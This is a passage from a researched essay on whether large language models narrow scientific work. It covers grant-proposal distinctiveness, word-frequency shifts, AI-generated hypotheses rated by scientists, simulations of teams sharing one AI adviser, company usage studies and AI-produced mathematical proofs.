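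The result also depends somewhat on how the team detects LLM writing. When they repeated the analysis with detectors built from three other models, the one based on Google's Gemini showed no significant link between LLM use and distinctiveness. The team argues that GPT-3.5 best matches what scientists were using when ChatGPT first spread. That is a good answer for 2023 but a weaker one for 2025, when many people had moved to newer models.

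Comparing scientists with themselves also cannot remove one selection effect. A scientist may write an ambitious proposal with great care and let a chatbot help with a routine one. The routine proposal would be closer to what the agency usually funds, but not because of the chatbot. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as correlations.

Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) was less careful. Its headline presents the link as cause and effect, and the article says the ideas "often replicate prior projects". But the team measured average distance, which does not identify replicas. A proposal close to the mainstream would score as ordinary even if nobody had proposed it before, and a near-copy of one very unusual grant could score as distinctive.

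They also found that proposals with more LLM use differed no more from the same scientist's earlier proposals. So scientists do not seem to be leaving their own subjects for popular ones. They may be choosing more conventional projects within their own subjects, or describing their usual projects in a more conventional way.

### Wording, ideas, topics and funded plans

The strongest evidence that chatbots have changed science is in its wording. Of the 14,484 common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tracked, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell. "Delve", a notorious sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. The changes were largest in computer science, where researchers adopted LLMs early, and smallest in mathematics.

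But papers can share some favourite words without being alike overall. Bekkerman and colleagues also counted the different words in each 50-word stretch, and found no significant change after 2022 in any discipline. They did find that the share of computer science papers with seven standard sections in the same order grew from 1% in 2015 to 19% in 2025. That trend was well under way before ChatGPT, which fits Farrell's argument that scientists were writing to fit genres before LLMs could help them.

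There is less evidence about ideas. Doron-Arad and Mossel had one AI model summarise each matched passage in 20 words or fewer, and had another judge whether two summaries expressed the same idea. Of 9,943 matches with scientific content, the second model judged 614 to express the same idea. There were 155 of these in the six years from 2015 to 2020 and 139 in 2025 alone. But the number of matches of every kind also grew several times over, so matched passages may be no more likely to share an idea than before.

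Two papers can also contain passages that share an idea but report different discoveries. To illustrate a match, Doron-Arad and Mossel wrote two passages about how starlight passing through a distant planet's atmosphere shows what the atmosphere contains. Two astronomers could both explain this and then report on different planets. None of the researchers compared the main contributions of whole papers, so we still don't know whether chatbots have made scientists' central ideas more alike.

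Chatbots have not clearly narrowed the range of topics. Besides the results on average distance, evidence comes from *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), in which Nee, Zhong and Ni examined 47,959 articles in six fields. They measured each paper's breadth, meaning how far apart its topics are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Breadth fell by 0.0144 between 2010 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect. From 2023 to 2025, papers were narrower than expected from earlier trends in four fields and broader in two, and the average difference was not statistically significant. Breadth also did not change more in the subfields that had used AI most before 2019.

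Nee and colleagues measured the breadth of individual papers, which can shrink while the field as a whole covers as many topics as ever. But if chatbots were quickly pushing scientists towards the same subjects, at least one of these datasets would probably show some sign of it. A slower effect could still be too small to see after three years.

There is evidence that funded proposals with more LLM use are more similar to what the agencies funded recently. The rankings can't show whether the agencies now fund a narrower range of research, because the average rank would be about 50 every year even if all the proposals had become more alike. Qian and colleagues could test this by taking equal numbers of awards from 2021 and 2025, measuring how far apart the awards within each year are, and searching each set for close matches.

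## Would automated research stay with popular problems?

Until recently, chatbots mostly helped scientists with research that people had chosen and designed. AI systems can now suggest what to study and do much of the work, so their effect on science depends partly on which problems they take up. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a common fear that AI working within existing frameworks will produce a flood of useful but incremental results while discoveries that overturn a framework become rarer. Yong Li, a co-author of the *Nature* study, hopes for autonomous agents creative enough to broaden science again.

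Whether automated research stays with popular problems depends only partly on what AI suggests. People usually decide which suggestions to pursue, and companies decide which problems to give their strongest models.

### What AI suggests when scientists supply the puzzle

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge AI's ideas about the scientists' own work. Evans supervised the project, and the paper came out in June under a harsher title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

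The team collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each one, an OpenAI model extracted the hypotheses its authors had tested and separately described the puzzle behind them. The team gave other models only the puzzle and its background, and had them propose hypotheses. For a paper on why some patients stop responding to a drug, the models would get that question but not the authors' answer. The team then asked each paper's authors to rate five AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

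Bao and colleagues used embeddings to measure how much the hypotheses for the same paper differed. Ordinary language models tended to converge on similar ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range, and the team could not distinguish their diversity from that of human authors. This result fits poorly with the original title's claim that AI cannot "diverge", though it doesn't prove that reasoning models and humans are equally diverse.

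The 26 models are also old by the standards of December 2026:

| Kind of model | Models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini; DeepSeek R1 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| "Deep research" agents | OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research; Alibaba's Tongyi-deep-research | June to September 2025 |
| Without reasoning | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1; Grok-3, Grok-3-mini; LLaMA 3.1 (three sizes); Gemma 3 (three sizes); Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Lite; Phi-3-mini, Phi-4; Mixtral, Ministral; DeepSeek-V3; Qwen-Turbo | December 2023 to April 2025 |

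The newest of these models is more than a year old, and the oldest is three years old. Reasoning widened the range of ideas, and all the leading models now use it, so current models may well do better.

A more lasting limit is that scientists picked the questions the models were given. The experiment measured the range of the models' answers, so it cannot show which questions an AI system would pick for itself.

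The models' clearest weakness was in proposing null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does not improve memory. Every model, including a research agent with web access, proposed these far less often than human authors did. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Journals rarely publish null results, and much of what scientists know about failed approaches stays in notebooks, rejected grant applications and conversations.

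This weakness could keep research on popular problems. If 200 papers have linked a gene to depression, the most useful proposal might be that there is no link, because confirming it would free researchers to study something else. An AI system that proposes only new variations on the link would add to those papers instead. Scientists can ask for null hypotheses, but the valuable ones predict an absence that would surprise the field, so the system would still have to identify what the field expects.

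AI agents that run experiments may have a related fault. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a materials scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, and his team connected an agent to an atomic force microscope and had it gather its own evidence. He told Science News in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence clearly counts against a line of investigation. A laboratory run by such an agent would be slow to drop any problem, popular or not.

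### Which suggestions get chosen

The scientists in the survey were cautious too. When Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses each person had rated, probability predicted which ones that person would pursue about two and a half times as strongly as novelty did. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and senior researchers were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however highly they had rated it.

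Some of this is unsurprising, since the participants had already worked on the puzzle and presumably chose their own hypothesis because they thought it was the best. Still, if an AI system offers researchers a strange idea and a familiar one, they will probably spend their laboratory time on the familiar one.

A fully automated laboratory would need a way to choose hypotheses without a scientist's approval. Bao and colleagues had AI models rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models scored nearly every hypothesis somewhat above the middle of the scale, so they rarely rejected weak ones. They also strongly favoured AI-written hypotheses when rating novelty. A laboratory that relied on these ratings could keep producing familiar ideas while recording them as new.

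The team used the scientists' ratings to train a judge that beat the leading alternatives by up to 27%. However, a judge trained this way reflects what scientists find interesting now. Their views change as a field develops, and Bao and colleagues think that process is much harder to build into a model.

They also looked for similar patterns in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of papers that made no null claims rose sharply. The papers' average position in embedding space moved away from its 2010 position faster than before, and their spread shrank.

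This is weak evidence about AI, because it compares papers from before and after a date, not papers written with and without AI. The program that identified null claims also relies on wording such as "no effect", so it might miss a claim that a chatbot reworded from "the drug had no effect" to "outcomes remained comparable". And Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of a sudden narrowing over the same period.

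Bao and colleagues then modelled what happens to a field's knowledge when AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike. The standard formula for averaging n studies shows why this matters. If each study has error variance σ² and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the average has variance

σ² × ((1 − ρ) / n + ρ)

If each study's error has variance σ², the variance of the average error across 100 independent studies is 0.01σ². For 1,000 studies whose errors have a pairwise correlation ρ of only 0.1, it is about 0.10σ², ten times as large. Adding more studies cannot bring it below ρσ², because they all share part of the same error.

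In the full model, AI also adds a shared bias and suppresses null results. The best outcome comes from a mixture of human and AI research, with less AI in mature fields, because extra studies help most in fields that have few. This would make neglected fields the best place to use AI, although Hao and colleagues found that scientists use it most where data are plentiful. The team built AI's harms into the model, so the model can show how those harms would interact but not that they exist. Evans is also affiliated with Google, which made five of the 26 models in the survey.

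### When every team has the same adviser

If thousands of laboratories ask the same AI for advice, they may all settle on the same approach. Fazelpour and colleagues simulated this in August 2026 with an NK landscape, a model of searching for a good combination of choices that affect one another.

N is the number of yes-or-no decisions that make up a research strategy, such as whether to use machine learning or whether to test a drug in mice. K is the number of other decisions that affect how well each one works. Every strategy has a score, called its fitness, which is the average contribution of its decisions:

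f(d) = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N) / N

Here φᵢ is decision i's contribution, which depends on that decision and K others. If K is 0, a team can improve each decision separately and will eventually find the best strategy. When K is higher, a change that helps one team may hurt another.

Suppose there are only two decisions, whether to use machine learning and whether to do fieldwork, and the scores are as follows:

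| | No fieldwork | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| No machine learning | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machine learning | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A team that uses neither machine learning nor fieldwork scores 0.5. Adding only machine learning lowers its score to 0.4, and adding only fieldwork lowers it to 0.3. The best strategy is to do both, but a team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never find it, because it is stuck at a local optimum.

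In the main simulations, 100 teams faced 20 decisions, which allow about a million strategies. AI could advise on the ten "computational" decisions. Each team had the expertise to change only some of the 20 by itself. In each round, a team had a 10% chance of looking at the teams it was connected to and copying the most successful one, if that improved its own score. Otherwise it either tried changing one decision or asked the AI. Every attempt used up a round, even if it failed. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared the results with those of similar communities without AI.

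Their simplest adviser told every team to copy the computational choices of the best team in the community. In the two-decision example, the best team uses machine learning and fieldwork, so the adviser recommends machine learning to everyone. A team that does only fieldwork rises from 0.3 to 0.9. A team that does neither would drop from 0.5 to 0.4, so it rejects the advice and loses a round it could have used to try something else.

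This uniform advice therefore helped more when the problem divided cleanly into a computational part and the rest. When at least 80% of the dependencies stayed within one part, light or moderate use of AI improved the community's final average score. At 70% or less, AI brought little or no benefit, and heavy use did harm. The variety of strategies during the search fell by 25% on average, which was sometimes worthwhile because the teams were converging on something better.

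Uniform advice could also help at first and do harm later. Teams quickly copied the best strategy found so far and stopped looking for better ones. The community kept a small gain at the end when each team could change only five decisions by itself, but the early gains often turned into losses when each could change 15. The more capable communities had more to lose because they would have found better strategies without the adviser.

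Fazelpour and colleagues tried two other designs. A randomised adviser picked a team from the top tenth each time and recommended its computational choices. A personalised adviser recommended the single computational change that would most improve the strategy of the team asking.

| Advice | When the problem divides cleanly | When its parts depend on each other | Variety of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
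| Uniform | Helps at light or moderate use | Little or no help, and harmful at heavy use | Falls |
| Randomised | Helps even at heavy use | Little or no help, and harmful at heavy use | Falls |
| Personalised | Helps, but less | Helps substantially | Steady or slightly higher at light use |

Randomising gave teams more varied advice, but the advice still did not reflect what else they were doing. Personalised advice did reflect this, which is why it worked on problems whose parts depended on each other. It worked less well when the problem divided cleanly, partly because the adviser considered only one change at a time and led teams to the nearest solution that no single change could improve. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better, as did communities whose teams concentrated their own efforts on the decisions that AI could not help with.

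A real chatbot is probably between the uniform and personalised advisers. It answers a particular scientist's question, but has access only to what the scientist has written down. The simulated personalised adviser had access to a team's whole strategy and the true result of every possible change, and the teams could immediately tell good advice from bad. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that real advice would be less reliable and bad advice more harmful.

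All 100 teams were also working on the same problem. The simulation is about whether scientists would come to use the same methods, as Messeri and Crockett fear, and the teams could not switch to a neglected question. They did not compete for credit either, though such competition can lead scientists to pursue different work.

### Weak AI and strong AI

Whether AI leads scientists to familiar or novel work may depend on how capable it is. In Joshua Gans's two 2025 models, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, AI interpolates, filling in answers between things people already know. For example, if engineers know the strength of an alloy at 100 and 120 degrees, a weak AI might estimate it at 110. A strong AI might estimate it everywhere between 100 and 1,000 degrees if someone measured it at 1,000.

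Weak AI makes it easier to work between known points that are close together, so scientists do more incremental research. They pursue more novel work only when AI is strong enough. In the alloy example, the measurement at 1,000 degrees becomes much more valuable once AI can use it to fill in the results for lower temperatures. But when scientists spread out, the known points lie farther apart, which can slow growth even though each scientist has become more productive.

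In Bazzichi and colleagues' own model, nearly the opposite happens, and firms become first more adventurous and then more cautious as automation increases. Competition is a likely reason, since in this model a firm's rivals have the same AI and can soon replace whatever it invents. One of Gans's models gives each research firm the exclusive right to develop its own frontier, and the other adds rivalry among scientists only as an extension. Academic science may be closer to Gans's case than commercial research is, because a university scientist keeps the credit for a discovery after others have improved on it.

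If Gans is right, the *Nature* study is a poor guide to automated research, even if AI did cause the narrowing it found. Many of the AI papers in that study used methods that are weak by today's standards, such as support vector machines. However, Gans's models don't specify how capable a real system must be before scientists turn to novel work, so they can't be used to determine whether the systems of 2026 are capable enough.

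### How far scientists let AI shape their questions

In November 2026, OpenAI released a study of what academic scientists ask ChatGPT to do. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used automated tools to classify more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI programme for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

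The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) ("What do scientists use AI for?") that 68% of them also sent ChatGPT at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas. In about 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to help with. In about 36%, the scientist asked it to improve an existing idea, and in about 23%, to propose the question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked it to propose questions when they were exploring possible directions, but typically brought their own once they were developing a specific question.

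So people still supply most of the questions, but in a substantial minority of these requests they leave the choice to AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* ("580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal how scientists use AI"; 许, 2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, includes a warning from Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, that research could concentrate on the same hot topics when scientists use AI to come up with ideas. It also gives Liao's view that it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers and what wider effect they have.

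The study cannot show whether Bik's worry is justified. To protect privacy, the team saw only the category of each message, not its text, so they could not check whether ChatGPT had suggested the same questions to different people. The participants had also signed up for free access to ChatGPT, so they probably liked using AI more than most scientists do.

OpenAI has an interest in the results. Shan and Chatterji work there, and Liao is a paid contractor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) noted that the company sells access to ChatGPT and published the findings alongside plans to give more researchers free access. The finding that 98% of those surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery is also a forecast about the pace of research, not its breadth.

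Google's September study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), contains more direct evidence of caution. It combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, records of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time checking AI's output, and "a tilt toward safer questions".

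The backlog could help explain the tilt. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and a quarter of its ideas are safe. If it has 12 ideas, only three are safe, so at least seven of its tests must go to risky ones. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100, the laboratory has 25 safe ones and can use all ten tests on them, even though the share of risky ideas hasn't changed.

Most of the researchers on the project work at Google or Google DeepMind, and Google sells AI to scientists. That is a reason to be cautious about the reported hours saved, which are scientists' own estimates. It is less of a reason to doubt the tilt toward safer questions, since the company gains nothing from reporting it. But the tilt is also self-reported, and some of the same scientists said that AI had given them more insights from other fields. Both could be true, since a scientist could use an idea from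 a distant field on a very safe question.

AI companies have the records that would show whether their models lead many scientists to the same questions. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for example, is based on 207,000 research sessions.

### Answers to old questions

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond incremental work. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists other results from the same autumn, including a proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, and a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that lets mathematicians estimate more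 accurately how many primes there are up to a given size.

These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that AI trained on existing papers can only fill small gaps between them. Mathematicians had tried to solve some of the problems for decades. But humans had posed all of them, and several were among the best known in mathematics. The van der Schaar Lab, a machine-learning group at the University of Cambridge, argues that AI can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem, but struggles to revise the problem itself without further capabilities.

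The problems companies choose are poor evidence of what AI would choose, however. A company demonstrating its system has good reason to pick a famous problem, because few people would notice the answer to an obscure one. ScienceNet, the Chinese site that published 许's article, also reported in November that two large AI companies had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. That problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the best-known open question about the limits of computation. The two proofs are a useful check on each other, but they also show how easily automated research can concentrate on a famous question.

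Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI had a version of the local smoothing proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, the day after its models found the proof. A biologist may need months of experiments to test a hypothesis. Automated research may therefore favour questions whose answers are quick to check, which would include obscure problems in algebra as well as famous ones.

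Solving popular problems could still help neglected ones by freeing the people who work on them. In the earlier example, 100 researchers divided themselves between a popular problem A and a neglected problem B. When AI doubled each person's chance of solving A, nobody left it, because there was still credit to win. If AI solves A outright, no credit remains there, and all 100 move to B. Their chance of solving B is then

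1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

compared with 0.50 when only 34 people worked on it. AI that helps with a popular problem can keep the crowd in place, while AI that finishes the problem sends the crowd elsewhere.

In the example, the researchers can only move to B. Real mathematicians could move to the next famous problem, or leave the subject altogether, as many did after William Thurston's work on foliations. Their choice depends largely on whether they learn enough from the new proofs to find further questions in them. OpenAI seems to recognise this. In a statement quoted in *AI-assisted science* (Reece 2026), the company described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

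### Has AI opened a new question?

To open a new question, an AI system would have to generate one that nobody had asked and that other scientists then found worth pursuing.

The most promising case from the autumn of 2026 is in biology. OpenAI worked with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research to analyse existing data on how disrupting genes affected millions of mouse brain cells. Thousands of AI agents went through the data in 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America, and connected their findings with the scientific literature. They identified possible mechanisms for scientists to test. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the work as a way to find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

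Scientists may never have considered some of those mechanisms. But Alzheimer's and Parkinson's are already popular subjects, and the agents worked on a very large existing dataset, which is where AI would be used if the lamp-post explanation is right. The leads also still need testing, and Google's survey suggests that scientists already have more hypotheses than they can handle. If one of the leads takes biologists to a mechanism that nobody was studying, it will be a much better example of AI opening a question.

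In physics, AI seems to have come in at a later stage. OpenAI's *Science* page describes a candidate way to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a lattice, or grid of points. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model "helped turn the idea into a detailed proof". That is a substantial contribution, but the wording suggests that the idea came first. Physicists had also wanted such a definition for decades.

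In *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025), researchers gave an AI system the role of a scientist in a computer-supported genetics laboratory and had it investigate a Nobel-worthy discovery. The system made only incremental discoveries. The experiment dates from March 2025 or earlier, so it is better evidence about the models of that time than about current ones.

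None of these cases yet amounts to the creative agent Li hopes for. Bao and colleagues think such an agent would need a kind of built-in curiosity that drives it to look for anomalies and collect data it has not seen. They argue that systems which draw only on published papers can only recombine what those papers contain. The 2026 proofs show that recombination can achieve a great deal, at least in mathematics. But a proof needs no new observations, which may be essential for answering questions such as how a little-known animal behaves.

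AI could also broaden science without posing any questions itself. Scientists already have questions they consider worthwhile but don't pursue because the work would take too long or lead to too few papers. If agents made that work quicker and easier, scientists could pursue more of these questions. This may happen soon in fields that depend on computation. Elsewhere, Google's survey suggests that experiments are now the bottleneck, so generating ideas more easily would mostly add to the backlog of experiments.
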